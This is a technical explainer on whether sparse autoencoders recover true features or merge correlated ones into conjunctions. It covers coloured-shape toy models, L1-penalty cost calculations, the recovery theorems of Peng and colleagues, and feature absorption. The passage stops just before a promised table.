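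When features occur alone, explaining the data in terms of pairs becomes quite strained. To produce red alone, "red triangle" and "red circle" would have to fire at exactly the same strength, and such coincidences would have to happen on half or three-quarters of all inputs. It is much simpler to say that red occurred without a shape.

The small network's weights, which the SAE isn't trained on, show that the network treats red and triangle as separate quantities. The network restores the four original amplitudes with four outputs, each of which reads along one arm of the axis-aligned cross. Shehper's point is about what an SAE can learn from activations alone, and it doesn't follow that the choice of axes is arbitrary for the network.

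### The objection that the data favour the diagonals

A second commenter, Lawrence (probably Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher), thought the situation was worse than Shehper had said. In his view, the first two data sets do have preferred directions, the diagonals, which push the SAEs towards learning pairs.

He first considered equal amplitudes. Since red and blue never occur together, one signed number can stand for both, and likewise for triangle and circle. The two numbers always have the same magnitude, so every point lies on a diagonal. If the amplitude is $A$, an SAE with latents along the axes needs activations that sum to $2A$, while one with latents along the diagonals needs only $\sqrt{2}A$. He thought the same account roughly explained the second data set, where the points fill a square, which is longest along its diagonals.

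Till had described the same reduction in the L1 penalty and took it as evidence that the objective rewards the wrong dictionary. Lawrence drew a different conclusion, commenting that something like this reduction is why people expect the L1 penalty to find true features in the first place. If the penalty is supposed to find directions that describe the data compactly, and the diagonals do so, then the problem is with the data set.

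He called the diagonals the principal components of the data, meaning the directions along which the points vary most. Strictly speaking, that is wrong for both data sets. On an ideal plane, the variance is 1/3 in every direction, including along the axes and the diagonals, so principal component analysis would not single out any of them.

The diagonals differ from the axes in how the data's coordinates are distributed along them. With equal amplitudes, a point's coordinate along a given diagonal is exactly zero half the time, because the point lies on the other diagonal. With independent amplitudes, coordinates along a diagonal are most often close to zero and only occasionally large, whereas coordinates along an axis are spread evenly from −1 to 1. For the same variance, values that bunch around zero have a smaller average absolute value, which is what the L1 penalty measures. Lawrence's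 conclusion about the objective holds for both data sets, even though his explanation in terms of principal components doesn't.

### What each dictionary costs

One can check the argument by computing the average L1 norm for each cross. The calculation assumes an idealised plane, where the four features have length 1, the colour and shape lines meet at exactly 90 degrees, and the SAE reconstructs every point perfectly. The results are not measurements from the trained SAEs.

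Let a colour have amplitude $a$ and a shape amplitude $b$. The latents along the axes fire at $a$ and $b$. The latents along the diagonals fire at $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $|a-b|/\sqrt{2}$, and the two numbers add up to √2 times the larger amplitude. So the costs are

$$\text{axes: } a+b \qquad\qquad \text{diagonals: } \sqrt{2}\,\max(a,b)$$

When a single feature is active with an amplitude of 1, the sparsity penalty is 1 if the dictionary uses the axes and 1.41 if it uses the diagonals. When two features are active, the penalties are equal if the weaker feature has about 41% of the strength of the stronger one. Above that, the penalty is lower for the diagonals.

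When the two features have equal amplitudes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average amplitude is 1/2, so the sparsity penalty averages 1 with the axes and 0.707 with the diagonals. When the amplitudes are independent, the penalty still averages 1 with the axes. With the diagonals it rises to √2 × 2/3, or 0.943, because the larger of two independent draws averages 2/3. The diagonals now reduce the penalty by only about 6%, down from 29%, because many inputs have one feature much stronger than the other. They give a lower penalty on about 59% of the independent-amplitude inputs and a higher one on the rest.

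Now let a share $p$ of the inputs contain just one feature. On those inputs, the axes cost 1/2 on average and the diagonals 0.707. The average cost of the axes over all inputs is therefore $1-p/2$. For the diagonals, it is

$$\text{equal amplitudes: } 0.707 \qquad\qquad \text{independent amplitudes: } 0.943\,(1-p)+0.707\,p$$

The first expression does not contain $p$ because adding a shape of equal strength to a colour leaves the larger amplitude unchanged. Setting the losses equal shows that the dictionary of separate features has the lower loss above $p$ ≈ 0.59 for equal amplitudes and above $p$ ≈ 0.22 for independent ones. To reach these thresholds, red has to occur alone in about 41% of its appearances in the first case, but only about 12% in the second.

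The table gives the costs for the conditions in the experiment, along with L0.

| Condition | L1, axes | L1, diagonals | L0, axes | L0, diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amplitudes | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| Independent amplitudes | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent, 50% single features | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Independent, 75% single features | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 2 |

The L0 columns matter because the L1 penalty is only a substitute for the number of active latents. With equal amplitudes, the diagonals are better on both measures, which is a good reason to call them the right answer for that data set. With independent amplitudes, both dictionaries need two latents on almost every input, and the diagonals have the lower penalty only because it adds up activation strengths instead of counting latents. This is closer to the flaw Till described than to a success of the SAE, although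 the saving here comes from smaller activations, while in his example it comes from using one latent where two would otherwise fire.

In the last two rows, the axes are better on both measures. When an SAE learned pairs from these data, its dictionary had a higher L1 penalty than a dictionary of separate features.

### Whether imperfect reconstruction changes the answer

The L1 penalty makes a real SAE's activations slightly too small, and one might wonder whether this could make the diagonals the better choice after all. Suppose the SAE shrinks all its activations by the same fraction $s$. Under the loss that Anders and colleagues used, the reconstruction error is then $s^2$ on every input. If $C$ is the average L1 cost at perfect reconstruction, the loss is

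$$s^2+\lambda(1-s)C$$

This is smallest at $s=\lambda C/2$, where it equals

$$\lambda C-\frac{\lambda^2C^2}{4}$$

This expression grows with $C$ for every λ in the experiment, so the dictionary with the lower $C$ at perfect reconstruction also has the lower loss after shrinking. For example, with 75% single features and λ = 0.3, the loss is about 0.179 for the axes and 0.217 for the diagonals. This check doesn't cover encoders that shrink some activations more than others.

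The preference for separate features is not especially weak when single features make up 75% of the data, either. The diagonals' loss is 0.14 higher than that of the separate features in this condition. When the amplitudes were independent and no feature occurred alone, the diagonals' loss was only 0.06 lower, yet almost all SAEs found them. If the objective decided the result, the SAEs should have found the separate features at least as reliably in the 75% condition, where the difference in loss was more than twice as large. They did not, so the objective doesn't explain these failures. Training more likely got stuck before it reached the better solution.

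A very low λ may be an exception. At λ = 0.01, the difference between the two dictionaries in the 75% condition is only about 0.0014, so training barely favours either one. This may also explain the few SAEs that found true features in the independent-amplitude condition. They had a low λ, where the advantage of the diagonals was only about 0.0006, and a high learning rate, which makes training noisier. But the failures with 75% single features were not confined to low λ, since the team found no robust trend across the grid.

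The L1 penalty therefore explains the pairs in the first two conditions, though in the first they were also the simplest description of the data. But it doesn't explain the pairs that SAEs learned when most inputs contained a single feature, which the team presented as the strongest sign of a problem.

The calculation assumes an idealised plane, but the small network may have stored some features with slightly different lengths, or at angles that were not exactly 90 degrees, which would change the losses. In the 75% condition, the diagonals' loss is 23% higher than the axes', so a slight distortion would not reverse the order. A distortion could more easily reverse the diagonals' 6% advantage with independent amplitudes, but the trained SAEs agreed with the calculation in that case.

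### What Anders conceded and what he maintained

Evan Anders replied to Lawrence on the forum LessWrong (*All of Evan Anders's Comments + Replies*) and agreed with the criticism of the equal-amplitude data. He wrote that the real features in that data set were not the ones he had intended and claimed, so "the SAE isn't really learning 'composed features.'" He wished he had gone straight to the second data set, whose result had surprised him. He had not thought of looking at the principal components in the hidden plane, and said he now understood much better why the SAEs found the diagonals.

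He had also spent a month trying to construct better data, with features that combined in interesting ways and had some of the properties of language. By the end, he no longer thought that two sets of features with one active in each were the best way to study the problem.

Anders conceded less to Shehper. He accepted that different features could generate the same data, and gave his own example, in which red is half of one combination plus half of another. But he still considered it a failure if an SAE did not return the features the experimenter had put in, because researchers use SAEs to look for the underlying features of language models. He thought learning a different set of directions would be a real problem there.

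Anders used the word "the" as his example. Suppose an SAE has a separate latent for "the" in each of three contexts. In the toy model, adding "red triangle" and "red circle" recovers red, because the two shapes cancel. Anders did not know how to recover "the" from the three latents, because the contexts might not cancel. He also wasn't sure whether "the" was a real feature.

Knowing which latents to add is probably harder than adding them. If the word and the contexts are equally strong and all at right angles to each other, the sum of the three latents has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with "the", and the sum of nine such latents would reach 0.95, because the shared part adds up while the contexts point in different directions. But nobody has a list of which latents share a part in a dictionary with thousands of them, whereas in the toy model the experimenter already knows that "red triangle"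 and "red circle" both contain red.

Anders did find one aspect of Shehper's reply promising, namely that no feature went missing, unlike in Till's three-feature example. This was because the latents together covered the whole plane, even if they pointed in the wrong directions. Till answered that he expected features to go missing mainly when some were much rarer than others. This experiment did not test that prediction, because all four features were equally common. Till suggested varying how often features occur, how strongly they are correlated and how large the dictionary is.

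Another commenter, Logan Riggs, pointed Anders to the Conjecture team's larger experiment. Anders found its result encouraging but asked whether anyone had studied a large data set in which a few features were very strongly correlated with each other and almost never appeared with anything else. A failure on so few features would not show up in the Conjecture report's averaged scores. Riggs agreed and suggested adding such a pair to the data by hand and measuring the recovery of those two features separately.

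## The case that parts are recovered when the data are varied enough

Till and Anders both reasoned from three or four features. Peng and colleagues instead assume that a network stores a large number of true features and work out which dictionaries could describe its activations efficiently. They conclude, contrary to Till, that if the features occur in enough different combinations, a latent for a combination isn't worth including, and a good dictionary consists of the parts. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and verified the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, so any doubts about the theory should concern its assumptions.

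### Dictionary size, description length and richness

In this theory, a dictionary is a list of unit-length directions and a rule that assigns each activation a non-negative amount of each. Its size is the number of directions, which for an SAE is the width. Its description length is the largest number of directions the rule uses on any input. This resembles L0, but it is a maximum instead of an average, so a single input can raise it. For the fifteen coloured shapes, the factored dictionary has a description length of 2. The conjunction dictionary has a description length of 1 if colour and shape are equally strong.

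Peng and colleagues also require the directions to be well separated. In a dictionary $B$ with description length $k$, no mixture $v$ of up to $2k$ directions may come close to cancelling out:

$$\|Bv\|_2\ge\gamma\|v\|_2$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The condition makes descriptions unique. If two different descriptions gave the same activation, their difference would be a mixture of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero.

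If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are at right angles and $c=(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ is their conjunction, then $v_1+v_2-\sqrt2\,c=0$. A dictionary with a description length of 2 or more therefore can't contain two parts and their conjunction. This rules out Till's {1, 2, 1+2} but not {1, 1+2, 3}. Training an SAE doesn't impose this restriction.

The theory's only assumption is that the true features form such a dictionary, with $M$ features of which at most $K$ are active at once. The data are rich if every group of $K$ features occurs together, with amplitudes that do not all fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces. With $K=2$, "red" and "triangle" would have to occur together in infinitely many different ratios. If they were always equally strong, the data would not be rich, because every red triangle would lie on a single line.

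### Exact dictionaries

Theorem 1 concerns dictionaries that reproduce every activation perfectly. If the data are rich, such a dictionary must consist of the true features whenever it meets any one of these conditions:

- its description length is below $K$;
- it has size $M$ and description length $K$;
- it has fewer than $M$ directions and a description length below $2K$.

As a result, no exact dictionary has a shorter description length than the true one, and any exact dictionary with fewer directions has one at least twice as long. For example, if a network stores 1,000 features and up to 20 are active at once, an exact dictionary of 999 directions has to use at least 40 of them on some input. The theorem doesn't cover larger dictionaries with the same or a longer description length.

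The proof starts with the subspace spanned by a group of $K$ features. A dictionary has only finitely many groups of $k$ directions, and finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover a larger one. Because the data are rich, the span of some group of $k$ learned directions must therefore contain the whole subspace, which requires $k\ge K$.

If size and description length both match the true ones, each group of features spans the same subspace as exactly one group of learned directions. If two groups of features have only "red" in common, their subspaces intersect only along the red line, so the two matching learned groups share a single direction, which is red.

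For smaller dictionaries, Peng and colleagues link each feature to the learned directions needed to build it. They show that when $k$ is below $2K$, any collection of features is linked to at least as many learned directions. Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, then implies that each feature can be paired with a different learned direction, so the dictionary must have at least as many directions as features.

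They illustrate the idea with an invented word. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day, and who can use only a few words, might coin "sidewalktree". To describe a tree in a field, this person would have to combine it with a second word, such as "nosidewalk". The vocabulary would be no smaller than "sidewalk" and "tree", and describing a lone tree would take two words instead of one.

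But descriptions in the invented vocabulary can still be shorter on average, which is what matters for Till's argument. If 99 scenes in 100 show a tree by a sidewalk and the other shows a tree alone, the invented vocabulary needs an average of 1.01 words per scene and the ordinary one needs 1.99. Theorem 1 excludes the invented vocabulary because that vocabulary can't describe every scene. Amounts can't be negative, so no mixture of "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" gives a scene with more sidewalk than tree. Peng and colleagues note that the proof needs more than the intuition in their example.

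### Dictionaries that are too small

Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, deals with dictionaries that have fewer directions than there are features and reconstruct activations only approximately. It applies to any dictionary of size $m$ that uses at most $K$ directions per input and whose squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The data must satisfy three assumptions:

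- every input has exactly $K$ active features;
- whenever one feature is active, any other given feature is absent with at least some fixed probability $\rho$;
- the amplitudes of the active features vary jointly over the whole range from 0 to 1, with a density that is neither too high nor too low anywhere.

Let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these frequencies for all features outside the $m$ most common. The dictionary recovers feature $i$, in both its direction and its firing pattern, if

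$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of features. A larger dictionary leaves less in the tail, so the guarantee extends to rarer features.

The second assumption plays the same role as the shared "red" in the earlier proof. Intersecting groups that contain a feature isolates it only if every other feature is missing from at least one of those groups. If two features always occur together, no group contains one without the other, so nothing can separate them.

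The guarantee is very weak. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of the width. The steps of the proof also give a constant $C$ above $10^{20}$, even in the most favourable case with two active features. Since a feature can't be active on more than 100% of inputs, the tail would have to be practically empty for the guarantee to apply. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight.

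Theorem 3 extends the result to nested features. Its data consist of families with one parent and two children, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child. The dictionary then recovers the firing patterns of all three, but not necessarily their directions. If $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the amplitudes of parent and child, and $a_p$ and $a_c$ their directions, then for any $\mu\ge0$

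$$z_pa_p+z_ca_c=(z_p+\mu z_c)\,a_p+z_c\,(a_c-\mu a_p)$$

The right-hand side uses two latents that fire on the same inputs as before, but the child's latent now points partly away from the parent. A test of decoder columns could miss the child even though the child's latent fires on the correct inputs.

If a child's latent absorbs the parent's direction, $\mu$ is negative. The parent's latent would then have to have a negative activation whenever the child was much stronger than the parent, but activations cannot be negative. This rules out absorption only because the third assumption ensures that such inputs occur, so the argument fails for data where a child is never stronger than its parent.

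### Colours and shapes under the theorems

The two-colour, two-shape data of Anders and colleagues have $M=4$ and $K=2$. They aren't rich, because no input has two colours or two shapes. If the amplitudes are equal, the proportions never vary, which is a second reason the data aren't rich. A dictionary of the four pairs then describes every input exactly with one latent, below the true description length of 2. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to rich data.

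The recovery principle does not require richness, and its assumptions fit the data better:

| Assumption | Equal amplitudes | Independent amplitudes | Single features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of active features on every input | yes | yes | no |
| Each feature often occurs without any other given one | yes, $\rho$ = 1/2 | yes, $\rho$ = 1/2 | yes, $\rho$ of at least 2/3 |
| Amplitudes vary jointly over the whole range | no | yes | yes, when two are active |

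Suppose that the four features have directions at right angles in four dimensions and that their amplitudes are independent. Then all the assumptions hold, and a dictionary of four latents leaves nothing in the tail. An exact dictionary of this size with at most two active latents must therefore consist of the two colours and two shapes. Latents for pairs fail because a "red triangle" latent can't represent a red of 0.9 with a triangle of 0.3, and adding "red circle" would introduce a circle that nothing cancels. So the parts can be identifiable even though red and blue never occur together, as long as red occurs with both shapes in varied proportions.

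Anders and colleagues, however, used a plane, in which red and blue point in opposite directions and cancel. That violates the separation condition, so the theory doesn't cover their experiment. The single-feature condition also breaks Peng and colleagues' assumption that the number of active features is constant, but they made that assumption for simplicity, and nothing suggests that including examples of red alone would make red harder to find.

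Theorem 3 doesn't apply to these data either, because it requires each family to be sometimes absent when another is present. If we treat "has a colour" and "has a shape" as parents, with the colours and shapes as their children, both parents are active on every input.

### Simulations with a known number of active features

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data in 512 dimensions. In the first data set, every input was a sum of exactly eight features out of 4,096. The features had independent amplitudes, and their frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. The second data set had 1,024 families of a parent and two children, with four families active at a time. The SAEs kept only the $k$ strongest latents, with $k$ from 1 to 32, and their widths ranged from 128 up to the number of features. The team trained 468 SAEs on about a billion inputs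 each.

A feature counted as recovered in direction if some decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees. The choice of $k$ was important, but $k$ did not have to be exactly eight.

The team also measured how many latents had a counterpart in every wider SAE. With $k=8$ and a power-law exponent of 1.6, 94% to 96% of latents had one, judged by when and how strongly they fired. For the families, 92% to 99% did. When $k$ was far too small, firing patterns in particular stopped matching, so two SAEs can share a direction but use it on different inputs. Agreement across widths is weaker evidence than recovery, because SAEs could also learn the same conjunction at every width.

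These data only partly test correlated features. At an exponent of 1.6, the most common feature is active on about 90% of inputs, so every other feature usually appears alongside it. But outside the families, no two features occur together more often than chance would predict. The simulations therefore leave open the question Anders raised about a few strongly linked features in a large data set.

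On two real text-embedding models, SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. This overlap fits the theory, but it would also occur if the SAEs had learned the same conjunctions. For labelled hierarchies such as places and species, recovery was best at the two largest SAE widths, 65,536 and 131,072.

### What other recovery results assume about co-occurrence

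*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of co-occurrence more directly, by assuming that each feature is active independently of the others. It also leaves out the L1 penalty. It derives full recovery only in the limit where almost no input has more than one active feature. When several features are active at once, they can interfere. In one of the paper's examples, two features with opposite directions have amplitudes of 1.0 and 0.8. The activation contains only the difference, so their latents fire at 0.2 and 0. Colours don't interfere in this way because red and blue never occur together.

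Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique in that limit if the SAE has as many latents as features. For ReLU latents, the coloured-shape plane is a counterexample, since latents along the diagonals reconstruct even single features perfectly. The rotated dictionary is as good as the true one unless there is a penalty or a cap on the number of active latents.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this kind, with four true directions and a rotated dictionary that has almost no error. Its theory replaces the loss with one in which each input has a single active feature. The paper justifies this replacement when each of the $n$ features is active on at most one input in $n$, so that inputs have at most one active feature on average. The theory therefore covers hardly any co-occurrence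 of features.

The benchmark is denser than the theory allows, with 1,000 features each active on about 1% of inputs. An SAE that kept a fixed number of latents active recovered 85% of the features at a cosine similarity above 0.95, while one with plain ReLU latents recovered none. This is weaker support for fixing the number of active latents than it appears, because the ReLU SAE didn't fail by learning conjunctions. Its average best match was 0.21, far below the 0.71 of a two-part conjunction and not much above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions.

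*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) relies on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its main assumption is that few features are active at once. But Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that compressed sensing takes the directions as known, whereas an SAE also has to find them. The classical theorems for that harder problem assume that features occur in well-spread combinations, and Levine notes that the features in real networks violate this assumption by occurring together.

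Milder conditions may be enough. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) require that, for every feature, two random inputs sometimes share that feature and no other. They also require that, for any two features, an input containing the first and an input containing the second sometimes have no features in common. Coloured shapes meet both requirements, since a red triangle and a red circle share only red, and a red circle and a blue triangle share nothing. Under further conditions on amplitudes and directions, Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with low error learn nearly the same dictionary and activations. They do not prove that the SAEs recover known features.

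They also found that the encoder can be the obstacle. On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions, the latents that fired in pairs of SAEs with the usual one-step encoder had an overlap of only 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A five-step encoder raised the overlap to 0.997. This also matters for the theorems of Peng and colleagues, which allow activations to depend on the input in any way, while an ordinary SAE has to compute them with a single layer.

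### A cap on latents or a charge for each activation

Till's argument and the recovery principle are compatible because they concern different objectives. Peng and colleagues cap the number of latents that may fire and minimise only reconstruction error. If the cap equals the number of active features, merging two of them lets another latent fire, but no other feature needs it, so merging has no benefit. Under an L1 objective, merging them still lowers the penalty.

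In the coloured-shapes example, the four directions are again at right angles, with independent amplitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1. If two latents may fire, the dictionary of parts has no error, while the dictionary of pairs has an average squared error of at least 0.056. Under the L1 penalty, varied amplitudes give the parts the lower loss when the penalty is moderate but not when it is strong. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.095 for the parts and about 0.13 for the pairs. At λ = 0.5, it is 0.385 for the parts and at most 0.375 for the pairs.

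When the amplitudes are equal and at most two latents can be active, both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish between them. A cap of one would favour the pairs, so recovering the parts also depends on choosing the cap well.

No general theorem yet covers the objective that Till criticised, which is reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Levine lists this as an open problem, asking when every dictionary that minimises the objective recovers the true directions of correlated features, and when it merges features that occur together.

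## How often the parts must appear apart

No reconstruction objective can separate "red" and "triangle" if they always fire together and with equal strength, which settles one extreme of Levine's open problem. In that case, every activation is a multiple of $v_1+v_2$. Adding any vector to $v_1$ and subtracting it from $v_2$ leaves this sum unchanged, so infinitely many pairs of features would produce the same activations.

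If two features always occur together but their amplitudes range independently from 0 to 1, the activations fill a wedge whose edges point along the two features, so one could in principle recover both directions. When the proportions are fixed, an SAE can learn the parts only from inputs on which they appear separately.

### A parent and a child among four features

Some features are always accompanied by a more general one. The word "short", for example, always starts with S, but many other words do too. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built a toy model of such nested features, with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, all with amplitude 1. One feature, which later becomes the parent, or more general feature, fires on 25% of inputs, and the other three fire on 5% each. The team trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations,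 using a learning rate of 0.0003 and a very small sparsity penalty of λ = 0.00003.

When all four features fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The parent and the feature that later became its child still fired together on 1.25% of inputs, but the parent was absent from three-quarters of the inputs on which the child feature fired.

The team then changed the data so that the child fired only when the parent did, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The two unrelated features still got a perfect latent each, but the nested pair did not:

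| Latent | Fires on | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | parent without child | parent |
| Child's latent | parent with child | parent + child |

When both features are present, only the child's latent fires, at about 1.42. This is close to √2, the value at which a column of length 1 reproduces the sum of the two features. The team called this absorption because the child's latent includes the parent's direction.

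The team had first seen this in an SAE for a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, where one latent fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired there instead and supplied the "starts with S" direction. When the team removed that direction from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

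### How absorption differs from a dictionary of conjunctions

A conjunction dictionary for coloured shapes has no latent for "red". Under absorption, the parent feature still has a latent with exactly the right direction, but it doesn't fire when the parent and child occur together. The child has no latent of its own, only one for the conjunction.

The usual tests of recovery therefore give different answers about which feature the SAE has missed. If we look at the decoder columns, the SAE seems to have missed the child, because the cosine similarity is 0.71 for the child and 1 for the parent. If we look at when the latents fire, it seems to have missed the parent, because the parent's latent doesn't fire on a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent, while the child's latent fires on exactly the inputs that contain the child.

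Absorption is also easier for an encoder to produce than Till's {1, 2, 1+2}. His conjunction latent has to stay inactive when either feature fires alone, which requires a threshold that works only for certain amplitudes. A nested child never fires alone, so its latent can simply respond to the child. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amplitudes of parent and child, the encoder

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad z_2=\sqrt2\,x_2$$

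gives a perfect reconstruction at any overall strength, as long as the two are equally strong whenever they fire together.

### Why even a tiny penalty is enough

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss for a nested pair of features, a parent $f_1$ and a child $f_2$. They describe the degree of absorption by a number δ, which runs from 0, where the latents are the true features, to 1, where absorption is complete. The parent's latent has encoder direction $f_1-\delta f_2$ and decoder direction $f_1$, while the child's latent has encoder direction $f_2$ and decoder direction $f_2+\delta f_1$.

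On an input with both features, the latents fire at $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the penalty matters. If both features occur with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average L1 norm is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, whatever the value of λ.

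The proof overstates the saving, because it lets the child's decoder column grow to a length of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. If the column must have length 1, the child's latent has to fire more strongly, and the norm becomes

$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)+p_{10}$$

This also falls all the way to δ = 1, so the conclusion still holds. With the rates from the experiment, complete absorption lowers the average norm from 0.30 to about 0.27. At λ = 0.00003, this lowers the loss by only about 0.0000009, but training still reached the absorbed solution.

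*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) extends the comparison to a parent and child whose strengths always have the same ratio when they fire together, but aren't necessarily equal. The saving on each joint input is then the same as for any other conjunction latent. The paper also measures the share of the parent's total squared amplitude that ends up in the child's latent, which is 20% in the four-feature example. This share depends only on how the two features occur together, so adding dimensions or latents doesn't reduce it if those statistics stay the same.

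### When the child sometimes fires alone

Perfect nesting is an extreme case, so the team also let the child fire without the parent 5% of the time. They trained one SAE with λ = 0.005 and another with 0.02. The table gives the activations of the parent's latent, then the child's.

| Input | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 1.00, 0 | 0.98, 0 |
| Both | 0.61, 1.07 | 0, 1.40 |
| Child alone | 0, 0.93 | 0, 0.70 |

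At the lower penalty, absorption is partial. The parent's latent still fires on joint inputs, though more weakly. At the higher penalty, it doesn't fire on them at all.

In both runs, the child's latent may have tilted towards the parent. The activations fit a tilt of about 21 degrees in the first run and 45 degrees, halfway between the two features, in the second. At 45 degrees, whenever the child fires alone, the SAE reconstructs it at half strength and adds the absent parent at half strength.

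The tilt may also explain why, at the higher penalty, the encoder of the child's latent responded to the parent as well as the child, a result that puzzled the team. A latent at 45 degrees should fire at about 1.41 when both features are present but at only 0.71 when the child is alone, so its encoder has to respond to the parent too.

To see what the objective favours, let $p_{01}$ be the probability that the child fires alone and let θ be the tilt in radians. A small tilt lowers the penalty on each joint input by about λθ, because the parent's latent can fire less. It adds a squared error of about θ² whenever the child is alone. The total loss is lowest near

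$$\theta\approx\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{p_{11}}{p_{01}}$$

For small angles, θ² is much smaller than θ, so a slight tilt always lowers the loss. Absorption therefore doesn't suddenly begin at any particular co-occurrence rate. In the independent run, the formula gives a tilt of 0.000005 radians, which is too small to notice, so recovery looked perfect.

For the runs with 5% of child-alone cases, the formula predicts a tilt of about 3 degrees at λ = 0.005 and 11 degrees at λ = 0.02. The trained SAEs tilted much further. Either they had not reached the minimum, or the child fired alone less often than the 5% suggests. The experiment is better evidence that a stronger penalty gives more absorption than it is for any exact threshold.

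A cruder calculation compares only the two end points, the dictionary of parts {1, 2} and the fully absorbed dictionary {1, 1+2}. At λ = 0.02, full absorption has the lower loss when the child is alone in less than about 2% of its appearances. This threshold rises to 11% at λ = 0.1 and 27% at λ = 0.3. These figures assume features at right angles, amplitudes of 1 and an encoder that gives the best activations.

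### When the parent's strength varies

In another run the child was again perfectly nested, but the parent's amplitude varied around 1.

| Parent's amplitude | Child's amplitude | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent adds a fixed amount of the parent, about 0.78, each time it fires, and the parent's latent adds the rest. When the parent's amplitude is below 0.78, nothing is left to add, so the parent's latent doesn't fire and the reconstruction contains slightly too much of the parent.

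Varied amplitudes made absorption less complete here but didn't prevent it. They also made absorption harder to notice, because the parent's latent was still active on many joint inputs, and someone inspecting it might attribute its low values to a weak parent feature.

Absorption doesn't depend on the L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a batch TopK rule, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. They set it to keep an average of two per input. The data had twelve features, including a parent that fired 40% of the time and a child that accompanied it in 60% of those cases, and the SAE showed clear absorption. Each input had about 2.1 active features on average, slightly more than the two latents allowed, so merging the parent and child into one latent left room for another feature.

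### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires a latent whose encoder and decoder point in different directions. For the parent's latent, the encoder direction is "parent minus child" and the decoder direction is "parent". Forcing each latent to use the same weights for both prevents this mismatch, and an SAE trained this way recovered all the true features from the nested data.

The absorbed dictionary no longer works with tied weights and no biases. On a joint input, the parent's latent fires at 1 and the merged latent at 1.41, so their outputs sum to (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). The parent's latent can't switch off when the child is present without also changing its decoder direction.

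Tying the encoder and decoder weights also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, where every pair of features had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 or −0.1. At λ = 0.03, the SAE still absorbed the parent feature with untied weights but recovered all ten features with tied weights, although its reconstruction was no longer perfect. An untied encoder can reduce interference by tilting away from similar features, but a tied encoder can't do this without distorting the decoder.

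Tied weights would not stop a sparse autoencoder from learning pairs in the coloured-shapes model of Anders and colleagues. The latents for pairs in that model's plane already work with matching encoder and decoder weights, so an autoencoder with tied weights can still learn the rotated dictionary. The researchers who ran the absorption experiments had not tested tied weights on that data set, and warned that they might not help there.

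### A condition that every pair of latents must meet

The experiments cover only a few co-occurrence rates. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a more general condition by asking when a small change to a dictionary could lower its loss. The theory uses the L1 penalty and decoder columns of length 1, but instead of using an encoder, it assigns each input the best non-negative latent activations.

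For two latents with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, the test has four steps:

1. Take only the inputs on which latent 1 is off.
2. Find the largest activation of latent 2 on those inputs, and divide it by latent 2's average over all inputs.
3. Check that the result is at least 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two decoder columns.
4. Swap the latents and repeat.

In symbols, the first half of the test is

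$$\frac{\max_{z_1=0} z_2}{\mathbb{E}[z_2]}\ \ge\ 1-\cos\theta_{12}$$

This form applies if both latents are off on at least one input. Two latents that are never off together can also fail if their columns point in similar directions, because they explain much the same data and merging them does little harm.

To see the reason for the condition, suppose we absorb a little of latent 1 into latent 2 by subtracting a small multiple of $z_2$ from $z_1$ and adjusting the decoder to keep the reconstruction the same. On any input where latent 2 fires and latent 1 is off, $z_1$ would become negative, which isn't allowed. We would have to raise $z_1$ on every input to compensate, which increases the penalty. If latent 2 never fires without latent 1, there is no such input, so the subtraction avoids this increase.

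The rates from the four-feature experiment show how this works for features at right angles. The last two columns give the ratio in step 2.

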